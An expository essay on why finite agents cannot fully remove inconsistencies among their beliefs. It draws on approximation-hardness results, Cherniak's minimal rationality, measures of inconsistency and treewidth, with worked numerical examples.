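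The most general of these results is Prasad Raghavendra's. He showed in 2008 that, if the conjecture is true, semidefinite programming gives the best possible approximation for all constraint satisfaction problems (Quanta Magazine 2018). Semidefinite programming is the technique Goemans and Williamson use to place the points on the sphere. In the same year, Venkatesan Guruswami, Rajsekar Manokaran and Raghavendra showed that the conjecture also implies a limit of one half for ranking.

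OpenAI also released separate proofs that don't rely on the conjecture. They cover Max-Cut, Vertex Cover, the smallest repair when every label is "opposite" (Min-UnCut), and directed feedback vertex set, the problem of removing the fewest options so that no preference cycle is left. The last proof also limits how well a fast method can minimise reversals. If we replace each option with a pair of options and one comparison between them, reversing that comparison has the same effect as removing the original option.

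| Task | Best guarantee known for a fast method | NP-hard to guarantee | Relied on the conjecture before October 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfy the most three-part statements | 7/8 of them | Any larger fraction | No |
| Fit the most "opposite" labels | 0.878 of the maximum | Any larger fraction | Yes |
| Agree with the most comparisons | About half of them | Any larger fraction | Yes |
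| Reject the fewest beliefs when conflicts come in pairs | Twice the minimum | Any smaller multiple | Yes |
| Change the fewest "opposite" labels | A multiple of the minimum that grows slowly with the number of members | Any fixed multiple | Yes |
| Reverse the fewest comparisons | A multiple of the minimum that grows slowly with the number of options | Any fixed multiple | Yes |

Researchers had already proved weaker limits for some of these tasks. For Vertex Cover, Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed a proof in 2018 that it is NP-hard to guarantee a cover smaller than about 1.41 times the minimum size.

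Settling for near-coherence therefore helps only up to a point. A clerk can quickly find a division that fits 87 percent as many labels as the best one, but guaranteeing 90 percent is NP-hard. If the clerk instead wants to limit how many labels must be changed, there is no quick way to guarantee changing at most ten times as many as necessary, or even a thousand times as many.

### What a fixed fraction means for a growing agent

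If a fast method can guarantee satisfying only a fixed fraction of the constraints, the number it may leave violated grows in proportion to the total. When that fraction is seven-eighths, an agent with 8,000 three-part statements may violate 1,000 of them, and one with 8 million may violate a million.

The number of violations per belief can still rise, because larger belief sets may have more constraints per belief. Suppose the constraints are labels like the clerk's, and the best solution satisfies 99 percent of them. One agent has 1,000 beliefs, each involved in 10 constraints, and another has 100,000 beliefs, each involved in 100. Since every constraint connects two beliefs, the agents have 5,000 and 5 million constraints. If each agent violates 6.4 percent of its constraints, the smaller one has 320 violations, or 0.32 per belief, and the larger one has 320,000, or 3.2 per belief.

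These numbers show how much incoherence a fast method might leave in the worst case, so they don't predict how incoherent an agent will typically be. Goemans and Williamson tested their method on random graphs and found that it usually came within 4 percent of the best cut, much closer than the guarantee. The limits also don't apply to some kinds of problem. Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy showed in 2007 that if an agent has compared every pair of options, a polynomial-time method can come within any fixed percentage of the fewest possible reversals, such as 1 percent. The table's limits for reversals therefore apply only to agents that have left some pairs uncompared.

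Unique games also become easier when the constraints connect the items densely enough. *unique games a three act play* (2010) reports that Konstantin Makarychev and Yury Makarychev found a polynomial-time approximation method for expanders, which are networks where every group of items has many connections to the rest. In such a network, the items can't split into large groups that are each consistent internally but conflict with one another at only a few points. Xie notes that the hard cases in OpenAI's proof grow like a tower of exponents as the required accuracy rises, so the theorem gives little information about belief sets of a realistic size.

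### Consistency at the cost of lost beliefs

The limits in the table also don't force an agent to remain incoherent, because it can discard the constraints it violates and keep the rest, which are consistent. The clerk who fits 93.6 percent of the labels, for example, can forget the other 6.4 percent. But the agent may lose many beliefs that a better repair would have kept.

Heng recommends checking each change before accepting it instead of repairing the whole set later. For "same" and "opposite" labels, a program can check each new label in almost constant time by keeping a record of the groups of members whose votes it has linked so far. If the clerk rejects every label that conflicts with earlier ones, the set stays consistent, however large it gets.

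The result depends on the order in which the beliefs arrive. Someone who first accepts that today is Tuesday, and then receives fifty pieces of evidence that each imply it is Wednesday, stays consistent by rejecting all fifty. Someone who receives the evidence first rejects only the claim about Tuesday. Both end up with zero conflicts, so counting conflicts alone can't distinguish an agent that repairs its beliefs well from one that refuses to change its mind.

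## Minimal rationality: the argument from limited computation to a lower standard

It seems unfair to demand coherence from an agent that has no feasible way to achieve it. Many philosophers nevertheless held that every believer must be consistent. Donald Davidson, for example, thought we could not make clear sense of someone with cyclic preferences. In the 1980s Christopher Cherniak argued that this standard was too high and proposed one that finite agents can meet.

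### Cherniak's argument

*Minimal Rationality* (Cherniak, 1981) begins with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes wants to find a photograph that an opponent has hidden, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire". The opponent runs in and takes the photograph from its hiding place. Holmes could predict this because he knew what his opponent wanted and believed. Pedestrians rely on similar predictions about drivers whenever they step onto a crossing.

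The argument has six steps:

1. We can often predict what people will do from their beliefs and desires.
2. These predictions would fail if people never acted on their beliefs, never drew conclusions from them and never removed conflicts among them.
3. So an agent must be rational to some degree to have beliefs at all.
4. No finite agent can draw every useful conclusion from its beliefs or remove every inconsistency.
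5. If having beliefs required perfect rationality, nobody would have any, and the predictions in step 1 wouldn't work.
6. So having beliefs requires an agent to draw some useful conclusions and remove some inconsistencies, but not all.

In support of step 2, Cherniak imagines someone who lives below a dam and supposedly believes that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains. If this person would never conclude that the dam will break, the two beliefs don't help us predict whether the person will flee. Unlimited inconsistency would also prevent prediction, because the person might hold the opposite of any belief and act on that instead. The agent must also avoid enough unsuitable actions, since a creature that behaved at random would eventually do something to fit any belief.

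For step 4, Cherniak points out that many people have spent their lives wondering whether the axioms of arithmetic imply Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. We still say these people accepted the axioms. A perfectly rational agent would find most of mathematics trivial. A finite agent would also be irrational to try to remove every inconsistency, because it would neglect more urgent things.

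Stich (1989), in *Minimal Rationality. Christopher Cherniak*, a review of Cherniak's later book, agrees that philosophers should give up the idealised accounts but is sceptical about step 2. One reason for doubt is that psychologists can sometimes predict mistakes, so a belief may help to predict behaviour even when the agent reasons badly from it. Cherniak could answer that psychologists who make these predictions still assume people act sensibly on most of their other beliefs. The argument against the ideal doesn't depend on step 2, because anyone who accepts step 4 and thinks that people have beliefs must agree that having them doesn't require perfect rationality.

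### The limit of 138 propositions

Cherniak's 1986 book, also called *Minimal Rationality*, supports step 4 with a calculation that Stich quotes. The calculation is for a computer that checks each line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. Cherniak calculates that even in 20 billion years, then the estimated age of the universe, this computer could not finish the table for a belief set with only 138 logically independent propositions.

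The arithmetic is right. If a proton is 10⁻¹⁵ metres across, light crosses it in about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. Twenty billion years is about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so the computer checks about 1.9 × 10⁴¹ lines. That is enough for 137 propositions, but 138 need 3.5 × 10⁴¹. By modern measurements, the proton is about 1.7 times as wide and the universe is 13.8 billion years old, which lowers the limit to 135 propositions.

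The calculation assumes the computer checks one line at a time. But even if each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ protons in the observable universe were such a computer, together they could handle only about 400 propositions.

A more important assumption is that the agent checks for consistency with a truth table. Faster methods exist for many kinds of belief, so the calculation rules out only the truth-table method. Step 4 has better support from the theorem that no algorithm can check every set of beliefs containing "all" and "some".

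### Memory and its compartments

People also miss conflicts that would take almost no computation to find. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, explains this with a model from psychology. A person's long-term memory holds a vast number of beliefs, but only those in a small active memory can affect actions or combine to produce new conclusions. Psychologists then estimated that active memory holds about six items, though later estimates are nearer four.

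Examining only a few beliefs at a time severely limits how thoroughly a person can check them for consistency. Suppose someone has 10,000 beliefs and examines them six at a time, spending ten seconds on each batch. Comparing every pair would take at least a year without sleep, and comparing every group of three would take more than 2,600 years.

A person must therefore search a small part of memory and hope that it contains the relevant beliefs. Choosing that part at random would almost certainly fail, so long-term memory groups related beliefs into compartments. In Cherniak's example, a man called Smith holds a lit match near a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. Smith knows that flames ignite petrol and that the match has a flame. But he has filed the match under sources of light, so he doesn't think of ignition when he needs to see.

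Scientists make similar mistakes. At least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures and that a clear spot means bacteria aren't growing there. Cherniak suggests that they had filed the first fact under laboratory contamination and the second under microbiological theory, so they didn't consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria from growing.

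If an agent divides 1,000 beliefs into ten compartments of 100 and looks for conflicts only within each compartment, it checks only about 10 percent of all pairs and 1 percent of all groups of three. This avoids most of the work, but if conflicts were scattered at random, the agent would miss about 90 percent of those between two beliefs and 99 percent of those among three. Grouping beliefs by subject reduces the share it misses, because beliefs about the same subject are more likely to conflict.

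Very small compartments would break the belief set into unrelated pieces, while very large ones would take too long to search. Cherniak concludes that "Global rationality requires some local irrationality." The argument shows only that an agent with this kind of memory needs some compartments. As Cherniak acknowledges, it doesn't show that people's compartments are the best possible.

Gilbert Harman reached a related conclusion in *Change in View* (1986). He denies that people ought to believe everything their beliefs imply, because they should not clutter their minds with trivialities. Someone who believes that it is raining could infer that either it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, and could go on drawing such conclusions forever. Each conclusion is true if the original belief is, but storing them would use up memory and make useful beliefs harder to find.

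Harman also suggests that someone who notices an inconsistency but can't see how to remove it without great effort or loss may do best to keep the conflicting beliefs for now and avoid drawing conclusions that depend on the conflict. This is often sensible, since finding the smallest repair can be NP-hard and a hasty repair can discard true beliefs. Some of an agent's remaining conflicts may therefore be ones it has noticed and chosen to leave unresolved.

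### How much is "some"?

Daniel Dennett asked what could guide the choice of a standard below perfection. A rule that an agent must make "some but not all" of the useful inferences doesn't specify which ones or how many, so it seems almost any performance could satisfy it.

Cherniak replies that psychology fills in the detail. People find some inferences much easier than others, and failing to make an easy one counts more heavily against having the belief. Failing to combine two beliefs is also worse if the person is thinking about both at once. Some vagueness remains, but vague claims can be useful. For example, we can warn someone not to sit on a fragile antique chair even if we don't know exactly how much weight it will bear.

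This reply makes the standard depend on the kind of agent. Cherniak leaves open whether there are any inferences that every believer must be able to make. Evnine (2001) argues in *The Universality of Logic* that there are, and that a creature that found all the basic steps of logic too difficult therefore could not be rational.

Hoek's *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* offers a sharp boundary instead. He treats each belief as an answer to a question, and each question as a way of dividing up the possibilities. "What month is it?" is part of "What date is it?", because any complete answer to the second also answers the first. A minimally rational agent's view on a question must match its view on every part of that question. Someone who believes it is 13 March must therefore believe it is March.

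Under the same rule, a minimally rational person cannot believe both that Jill and Jack are over 21 and that Jane and Jill are under 18, since the two beliefs conflict about Jill's age. But Hoek's standard allows someone to believe that Hob is taller than Nob, that Nob is taller than Cob, and that Cob is taller than Hob. The first two beliefs both concern Nob's height, but neither specifies it, so they don't conflict about it. The same is true of the other pairs.

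The clerk's three conflicting beliefs about how Ann, Ben and Cora voted also pass Hoek's test. To notice the conflict, the clerk has to ask how all three voted. That question has eight possible answers, and the same question about 100 members has about 10³⁰. Hoek's test therefore roughly separates conflicts an agent can find by comparing two answers from those that may require a much larger search.

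Hoek's standard is stricter than Cherniak's in one respect. Cherniak requires an agent to remove only some of its inconsistencies, so even some direct contradictions between beliefs may remain. A forgetful person who sometimes holds two opposite answers to the same question can therefore meet Cherniak's standard but not Hoek's.

Other philosophers explain such cases by dividing a person's beliefs into fragments. Each fragment is consistent, and different fragments guide the person in different situations. David Lewis wrote in 1982 that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He had never used all three beliefs at once.

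Hoek objects that fragments make prediction too hard. If someone believes a statement in one fragment, another fragment may still contain its denial, so we can infer little about what they don't believe from what they do. Hoek finds it arbitrary to require that every two fragments be consistent with each other, since we could equally require it of every four or five. It is also unclear how isolated fragments would stay in agreement. Cherniak's compartments are less vulnerable to this objection because beliefs in different compartments can still come to mind together, though they are less likely to.

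### Reasoning to a fixed depth

Computer scientists have made "some but not all" precise by limiting how deeply an agent reasons. In *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning*, Chen, Saffidine and Schwering (2018) study a logic in which beliefs have levels. At level 0, the agent has its stated beliefs and whatever follows by simple elimination, such as inferring "B" from "A or B" and "not A". Each further level lets the agent reason by cases about one more question.

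Suppose an agent believes that Sally's father is Frank or Fred, and that whichever of them is her father is rich. At level 0 it doesn't conclude that Frank or Fred is rich. At level 1 it can consider each possible father in turn. If Frank is the father, Frank is rich, and if Fred is, Fred is rich. The first belief rules out anyone else, so the agent can conclude that Frank or Fred is rich.

For any fixed level, a program can work out what the agent believes in polynomial time, but the power rises with the level. If the beliefs and the query have a total length of *n*, the known bound at level *k* grows as 2ᵏ × *n*ᵏ⁺³. For a length of 1,000, ignoring constant factors, the bound is as follows:

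| Level | Bound on the number of steps | Time at a billion steps a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10⁹ | 1 second |
| 1 | 2 × 10¹² | 33 minutes |
| 2 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 46 days |
| 3 | 8 × 10¹⁸ | about 250 years |

The wedding host's beliefs illustrate the levels. If four guests have all quarrelled with one another and there are three tables, the host at level 1 considers each table for Ann. That leaves two tables for each of the others, so no conflict appears yet. At level 2, the host also considers each remaining table for Ben, and the conflict appears because Cora and Dan have only one table left between them.

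A conflict that involves more beliefs is not necessarily deeper. Suppose 501 guests form a ring in which each has quarrelled with the next, and Finn has quarrelled with all of them. The host again needs only two levels, one for Finn and one for any guest in the ring, because elimination then forces every other seat. But with 30 tables and 31 guests who have all quarrelled with each other, the host needs 29 levels. The host could still find that conflict at once by counting the guests and tables, so its depth depends on the method of reasoning.

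Limited reasoning can be harder to analyse than unlimited reasoning. Chen and colleagues also prove that deciding whether an agent believes something at a given depth of reasoning is PSPACE-complete when the depth is part of the input. Deciding whether a conclusion follows with no limit on depth is only in coNP.

This happens because a limited agent has to choose its case splits carefully, and the best second question may depend on the answer to the first. The problem resembles a game in which the agent picks a question, an opponent picks the worst answer, and the agent must reach its conclusion within *k* rounds. An agent with unlimited splits can consider every question. So a limited agent can quickly determine what it believes at level 1 or 2, but it has no fast general way to tell which level a problem requires.

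Other logics limit different abilities. For example, *Depth-bounded epistemic logic* (2023) limits how many layers of "Ann knows that Ben knows" an agent can follow.

These proposals answer the complaint that no standard below perfection can be precise. They don't establish which standard is right, and they can give different verdicts on the same case. Hoek's standard permits the clerk's three beliefs about the ballot, but an agent at level 1 would find the conflict by considering how Ann voted. The choice between standards has to depend on what the standard is for and what the agent can do, as Cherniak thought.

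### Hard cases and ordinary ones

Another objection is that hardness theorems describe the worst case, while everyday beliefs may be easy to check. Programs do often handle practical cases quickly. But a worst-case theorem is enough for Cherniak's argument, because the ideal standard requires an agent to remove every inconsistency that could arise, and a single infeasible case shows that the agent can't meet it.

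The theorems give much less support to the claim that people's actual inconsistencies are excusable. Smith's mistake with the match involves only a few beliefs, and a simple program given all of them would find the danger at once. The mistake therefore comes from the limits of human memory rather than from NP-hardness. A computer that can hold a million statements in active memory need not make it, but the theorems still apply to that computer.

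Cherniak also argues that people can use quick, imperfect rules of thumb without being irrational. An agent can't always stop to work out what to think about next, because that would itself require thinking. Cherniak suggests that natural selection and learned habits determine many of these choices.

Patricia Rich, Mark Blokpoel and colleagues question whether adaptation can do this reliably. In *Naturalism, Tractability and the Adaptive Toolbox*, they prove that finding a set of rules of thumb guaranteed to meet even a modest standard is itself intractable. This undermines any assumption that evolution or learning must have given us good rules. Our rules may still be good, because an unguided process can produce a good result without a guarantee, and the theorem again concerns the worst case.

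### Whether inability removes the ideal

Cherniak distinguishes the minimum needed to have beliefs from what an agent ought to do. To be fully rational in a practical sense, an agent must make every feasible inference that seems useful given its beliefs and desires. Someone who forgets to make one of these inferences has made a mistake but still has beliefs. Neither standard requires an inference that would take until the end of the universe, because people have no obligation to do what they can't.

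Defenders of the ideal can accept this and still say that coherence is better. David Christensen argued in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004) that a standard of evaluation can be correct even if no human can meet it. On this view, an agent who is unable to meet the standard is excused but still falls short of it. A clever bookmaker can take money from the commuter whose probabilities for rain and a late train are incoherent, even if the commuter could not have found the error.

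Physicists use unattainable ideals too, such as planes without friction. Hooker (1994), in *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, separates idealisations that change only quantities, and can be reversed, from those that leave out something essential. Adding a little friction to the model of a frictionless plane gives a close description of a real one. But a theory of agents with unlimited computation leaves out decisions about what to check, what to remember and when to stop thinking, and adding a small error to each of the ideal agent's beliefs wouldn't supply them.

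Christensen's ideal can be used to measure how far an agent's beliefs are from coherence, but it is a poor guide to what the agent should do next. It is therefore compatible with Cherniak's standards. We can use those standards to judge which agents have beliefs and which mistakes they should have avoided, and use the ideal to judge what would be better if achieving it took no computation.

However, consistency may not be the right ideal for beliefs held as simply true or false. Suppose an author is 99 percent sure of each of 1,000 independent statements in a book. The chance that all of them are true is about 0.004 percent, so the author should also believe that the book contains at least one mistake. These 1,001 beliefs can't all be true. Philosophers call this the preface paradox.

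Cherniak traces much of the preface paradox to an unrealistic picture of memory. A person with a huge set of beliefs probably has some inconsistencies already, so admitting to a mistake adds little harm. But better memory wouldn't remove the paradox, because an author who could check all 1,001 beliefs instantly would still have good evidence for each one. The author's degrees of belief are coherent, and the conflict arises only if we count each high probability as a full belief. Some inconsistency therefore comes from uncertainty about the world and would remain even with unlimited computation.

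### What coming closer to coherence is worth

Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel argued in *Why Be (Approximately) Coherent?* (2018) that an agent that can't make its degrees of belief coherent can still gain some of the benefits of coherence by moving them towards it in the right way. With some other goals, getting close can be worthless, as when someone jumps most of the way across a ravine. Staffel developed the argument in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019).

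The commuter's figures illustrate the point. They were 0.6 for rain, 0.7 for a late train and 0.2 for both. One common measure of inaccuracy takes the gap between each figure and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, then squares the gaps and adds them up. The closest coherent figures are about 0.567, 0.667 and 0.233. They are more accurate than the original figures whatever happens:

| Outcome | Inaccuracy of the original figures | Inaccuracy of the closest coherent figures |
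| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain, late train | 0.890 | 0.887 |
| Rain, train on time | 0.690 | 0.687 |
| Dry, late train | 0.490 | 0.487 |
| Dry, train on time | 0.890 | 0.820 |

Going only halfway still cuts the bookmaker's guaranteed profit from 10 cents to 5 and makes the figures more accurate in every outcome.

But becoming more coherent can make an agent less accurate. The commuter could also reach coherence by lowering the chance of a late train from 0.7 to 0.6 and leaving the other figures alone. If the train is late, the new figures are less accurate than the old ones by 0.07 on the same measure.

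Finding the closest coherent figures for a large belief set can be very hard, but an agent can benefit from fixing a single conflict. The commuter's figures break the rule that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) can't exceed 1. This rule holds in every possible state of the world, so the smallest change that satisfies it brings the figures closer to the truth in every state, even if conflicts remain among thousands of the commuter's other beliefs.

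This gives minimal rationality some support that Cherniak's argument lacks. Correcting some conflicts qualifies an agent as a believer, and each correction of this kind also makes its beliefs more accurate, however many conflicts remain. Even then, the number of conflicts may not fall, because the new figure for rain may conflict with other beliefs that the old one fitted.

### What follows for more capable agents

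Cherniak's limits apply to any finite agent. He notes that even a creature with the resources of an entire galaxy, and all the time until the heat death of the universe, could not meet the ideal. An inconsistency in a very capable agent is therefore no evidence that it lacks beliefs or isn't an agent.

We can reasonably demand more of an agent with more resources. An inference that is infeasible for a weaker agent may be easy for a stronger one, which then has no excuse for missing it. An agent that can hold twelve beliefs in active memory instead of six can examine 220 groups of three instead of 20, so we can expect it to notice more conflicts among the beliefs it is considering.

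However, the demands may rise slowly compared with the resources. In the table of reasoning levels, going from level 1 to level 2 multiplies the bound by 2,000. If a machine 2,000 times faster used that method on inputs of the same length, it would gain only one level in the same time.

Cherniak's practical standard requires an inference to seem useful as well as feasible. A capable agent has more valuable things to do with its time, so it may reasonably leave some conflicts that it could easily find. It should check more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences. Cherniak's argument doesn't establish whether a capable agent ends up with fewer conflicts than a weaker one, because that depends on how it uses its resources and how many beliefs it acquires.

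Other standards for limited agents leave a similar gap. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, describe minimal rationality as a lower bound on an agent's reasoning ability. They instead propose bounded optimality, which requires the agent's program to do as well in its environment as any program its hardware could run. Such a program would remove a conflict only if removing it were worth the computation. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) sets a standard for agents that face a long series of decisions and leaves open whether a modified version of that standard would imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

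## How cost and conflict grow with the size of a belief set

An agent that learns a hundred times as much may have far more than a hundred times as many conflicts among its beliefs. The increase depends on how many others each belief bears on. The pattern of these links also determines how much computation is needed to check the whole set.

### A simple model

As an illustration, suppose a hypothetical agent has *n* beliefs, each of which bears on *d* others, and each of these links has probability *p* of being a conflict. Each link joins two beliefs, so there are *nd*/2 links and an expected *pnd*/2 conflicts.

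If each belief bears on 10 others and each related pair has a probability *p* of 0.001 of conflicting, an agent with 1,000 beliefs has about 5 conflicts and an agent with 100,000 has about 500, so the number of conflicts per belief stays the same. If every belief bears on every other, the smaller agent has about 500 conflicts and the larger has about 5 million, so the number per belief rises a hundredfold.

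| | 1,000 beliefs | 100,000 beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten links per belief: total conflicts | 5 | 500 |
| Ten links per belief: conflicts per belief | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Every pair linked: total conflicts | about 500 | about 5 million |
| Every pair linked: conflicts per belief | 0.5 | 50 |

The model uses a fixed rate of 0.001 per link, so the total can rise as fast as the number of constraints, as it can under the fixed-fraction guarantees for fast repair methods. Conflicts among three beliefs could grow faster. If every group of three had a constraint, a hundred times as many beliefs would mean a million times as many constraints, or ten thousand times as many per belief.

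A more capable agent may also make fewer mistakes, which lowers *p*. If every pair of beliefs is linked, *p* must fall a hundredfold for the larger agent to have the same rate per belief as the smaller one, and ten-thousandfold for it to have the same total. If each belief has ten links, *p* doesn't need to change to keep the rate per belief the same, but it must fall a hundredfold to keep the total the same. The number of links per belief might instead grow as the square root of *n*. The larger agent would then have ten times as many links per belief, and *p* would have to fall tenfold to keep the rate per belief the same.

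An agent can lower *p*, the share of links that conflict, by being accurate, without checking for conflicts. Two true beliefs never conflict, so every conflicting link has a false belief on at least one end. If all beliefs have the same number of links, *p* is at most twice the share of false beliefs. An agent with 1 false belief in 10,000 then has conflicts on at most 1 link in 5,000.

Complete consistency is much harder to keep than a low rate of conflict. If each link conflicts independently with probability *p*, the chance of having no conflicts is about e^(−*pnd*/2). With ten links per belief, that is 0.7 percent for the agent with 1,000 beliefs and about 1 in 10²¹⁷ for the agent with 100,000. For an even chance of complete consistency, the larger agent would need *p* to be about 1 in 720,000, or 1 in 7 billion if every pair of beliefs is linked. If the conflicts instead cluster around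 a few false beliefs, the chance of having none is higher for the same expected number.

Computing power that grows in proportion to the number of beliefs may not be enough to compare every pair. Suppose an agent with 1,000 beliefs has just enough computing power to compare all of its roughly 500,000 pairs every day. An agent with a hundred times as many beliefs and a hundred times the computing power can compare only 1 percent of its pairs each day. If each belief bears on only ten others, the larger agent can still check every related pair, provided it knows which pairs are related.

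### Measures that disagree

The 5 million conflicts in the last example could all come from about 50 false beliefs that each clash with nearly everything else. Giving up those 50 would leave the other 99,950 beliefs consistent. Such an agent is very incoherent if we count conflicts, but only slightly so if we count the beliefs it would have to give up.

The distinction between absolute and relative incoherence comes from research on inconsistent databases and other stores of knowledge. Besnard and Grant (2020) observed in *Relative inconsistency measures* that earlier work had ignored the distinction.

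In *Relative Inconsistency Measures for Indefinite Databases with Denial Constraints*, Parisi and Grant describe a family-history database with seven entries. One entry says that a man called Michael was born in 1643 and died in 1600. Three others together give people named Jennifer three different parents, though the database allows at most two parents per name. Michael also shares an identity number with a man called James, but that clash doesn't count as a further minimal conflict, because Michael's entry is already impossible on its own.

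This database gets a different score on each measure. It has two minimal conflicts, four of its seven entries (57 percent) belong to a conflict, and deleting two entries (29 percent) would make it consistent. *Measuring Inconsistency in Argument Graphs* (2017) describes another measure, which counts each conflict as 1 divided by the number of statements in it. Michael's entry counts as 1 and the three about Jennifer together count as a third, for a total of 1.33.

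These measures can also rank two agents in opposite orders. The agent in the earlier example believes today is Tuesday but has fifty other beliefs implying it is Wednesday. A second agent also has 51 beliefs, including ten separate pairs of contradictory beliefs.

| Measure | Tuesday agent | Agent with ten contradictory pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal conflicts | 50 | 10 |
| Share of beliefs involved in a conflict | 100% | 39% |
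| Share of beliefs the agent must give up | 2% | 20% |

The Tuesday agent looks worse on the first two measures and better on the third. The third is probably the most useful for an agent deciding what to repair, but it is also the hardest to calculate. Parisi and Grant show that, for ordinary databases and a fixed list of constraints, a program can calculate in polynomial time what share of entries are involved in conflicts. Finding the smallest share that must be deleted to remove the conflicts is NP-hard.

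Relative measures of inconsistency also have a weakness, because an agent could improve its score without resolving any conflicts. One of Parisi and Grant's conditions for these measures is that adding an entry that conflicts with nothing must lower the score of an inconsistent database, so the agent could memorise unrelated facts, such as a telephone directory. Absolute measures commonly avoid this problem by never giving a lower score when entries are added.

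A natural measure of incoherence in degrees of belief is the guaranteed loss from a Dutch book, once the stakes are fixed. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, divide this loss by the size of the bets and look for the bets that maximize the ratio. In their example, an agent gives a probability of 0.6 both to an event and to its opposite. It will pay $1.20 for two $1 tickets, exactly one of which will pay out, so it loses 20 cents. If the size of the bets is the sum of the two stakes, the rate of incoherence is 0.20/2 = 0.1. If it is the largest single stake, the rate is 0.2.

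The two versions differ in how they respond as an agent acquires more beliefs. Suppose one agent gives 0.6 both to an event and to its opposite, and does this for each of 100 unrelated events. A second agent gives 0.75 both to one event and to its opposite, and is coherent about the other 99. Dividing by the sum of the stakes gives the first agent a rate of 0.1 and the second 0.25. The first agent's rate is the same for 100 events as for one, because adding bets at the same rate of loss leaves the ratio unchanged. Dividing by the largest stake gives the first agent 20 and the second 0.5. Dividing by the sum therefore yields a measure that depends only on an agent's worst mistake, while dividing by the largest stake adds up mistakes about unrelated events, as an absolute measure would.

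Schervish and colleagues also consider dividing the guaranteed loss by the most the agent could lose. This gives an odd result when the agent overpays for a ticket that is certain to pay a dollar. The two losses are then equal, so the rate is 1 whether the agent overpays by a cent or by 50 cents.

Measures of incoherence can show that a common scientific habit is incoherent. Suppose a scientist tests whether a quantity is 0 or 1, using a measurement with normally distributed error, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. The scientist always tests at the 5 percent level, accepting a 5 percent chance of rejecting 0 when it is true. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, this policy is best for someone who starts out 76 percent sure that the answer is 0. If the standard deviation is 2, it is best for someone who starts out 67 percent sure. The starting belief should not change with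 the instrument, because an instrument's precision is no evidence about the quantity it measures. Someone who trades on the difference can guarantee that the scientist loses. The rate of incoherence, which is this guaranteed loss divided by the scientist's largest possible losses, can be as high as 0.083. An agent that applies one fixed rule to many situations can therefore contradict itself.

### Treewidth

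The model counts conflicts that an agent can find by examining one link. Finding a conflict that runs through many links can take far more computation. How much more depends on how tangled the links are, and the usual measure of that is *treewidth*.

The wedding host has three tables for the ring of 501 guests and Finn, who has quarrelled with all of them. There are about 3 × 10²³⁹ ways to seat everyone, but the host can check whether any of them is valid by going round the ring one guest at a time. After reaching the tenth guest, the host needs to remember only which of the 27 combinations of tables for Finn, the first guest and the tenth guest leave a valid seating for everyone in between. To add the eleventh guest, the host considers three tables for each combination, which makes 81 cases, and then forgets the tenth guest's table. The whole check takes about 40,000 cases.

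This works because the host can arrange the guests into overlapping groups of four, each containing both Finn and the first guest, plus two neighbours from the ring. In general, we arrange the variables into groups and connect the groups in a tree, which is a network without loops. Any two linked variables must appear together in some group, and the groups containing any given variable must form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth *w* is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that makes that group as small as possible. It is 1 for a simple chain of quarrels and 3 for the ring with Finn.

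If each of *n* variables has *v* possible values, checking takes roughly *n* × *v*^(*w*+1) steps. The number of variables only multiplies the cost, while the treewidth is in the exponent. For true-or-false propositions, at a billion steps a second, the bound gives the following times:

| Propositions | Treewidth | Steps | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 4 millionths of a second |
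| 1,000,000 | 1 | 4 million | 4 thousandths of a second |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 2 × 10¹² | 35 minutes |
| 1,000 | 50 | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 71 years |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3 × 10³³ | 80 quadrillion years |

This method can therefore check a large belief set quickly, yet be impractical for a much smaller one whose propositions are more interconnected. It can also calculate exact probabilities in a Bayesian network with a similar amount of computation, if we link to each other all the propositions that directly influence the same proposition.

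Heng notes that when the overlaps between agents' views form a tree, agreement wherever two views overlap guarantees that they all fit together. If the overlaps form a loop, the views can agree at every overlap and still not all fit together, as with the clerk's beliefs about Ann, Ben and Cora. This is one reason to give a team a central hub that holds all the shared information. The overlaps then run only between the hub and each member, so they form a tree.

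A single belief that bears on everything adds at most one to the treewidth, because we can put it in every group of variables. Each extra link between two subjects also adds at most one. The treewidth becomes large when many links cross one another. In a 100-by-100 grid, for example, each variable bears on at most four others, but the treewidth is 100.

Keeping the number of links per belief low therefore doesn't guarantee that checking takes little computation. In the model with ten links per belief, the rate of conflict stays constant as the number of beliefs grows. But if those links join beliefs at random, the treewidth almost certainly grows in proportion to *n*, so the bound grows exponentially. An agent can avoid this if new beliefs mostly link to others about the same subject, which is the assumption behind the compartments in Cherniak's account of memory.

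Until October 2026, theorists had strong reasons to think the bound was nearly the best possible. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, implied that no algorithm for the seating problem could replace *v* with a smaller number in the exponential factor. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique and Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) lists many tight lower bounds that relied on these two hypotheses, both of which are now known to be false. The broader conclusion about treewidth still holds if the older hypothesis from 1990 is true. Brunner and colleagues show that finding the fewest tables would then still take more than about 2^(*w*^0.99) steps in the worst case, ignoring factors polynomial in the input size.

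Treewidth also affects programs that don't use this method. *Hardness of Random Reordered Encodings of Parity for Resolution and CDCL* (2024) tested a modern satisfiability program, CaDiCaL, on sets of statements about whether the number of true propositions in a group is odd or even. Its running time grew exponentially with treewidth. The treewidths were also hard to calculate. Each network had only 100 points, but the researchers could find the exact treewidth of only 30 networks within a one-hour limit.

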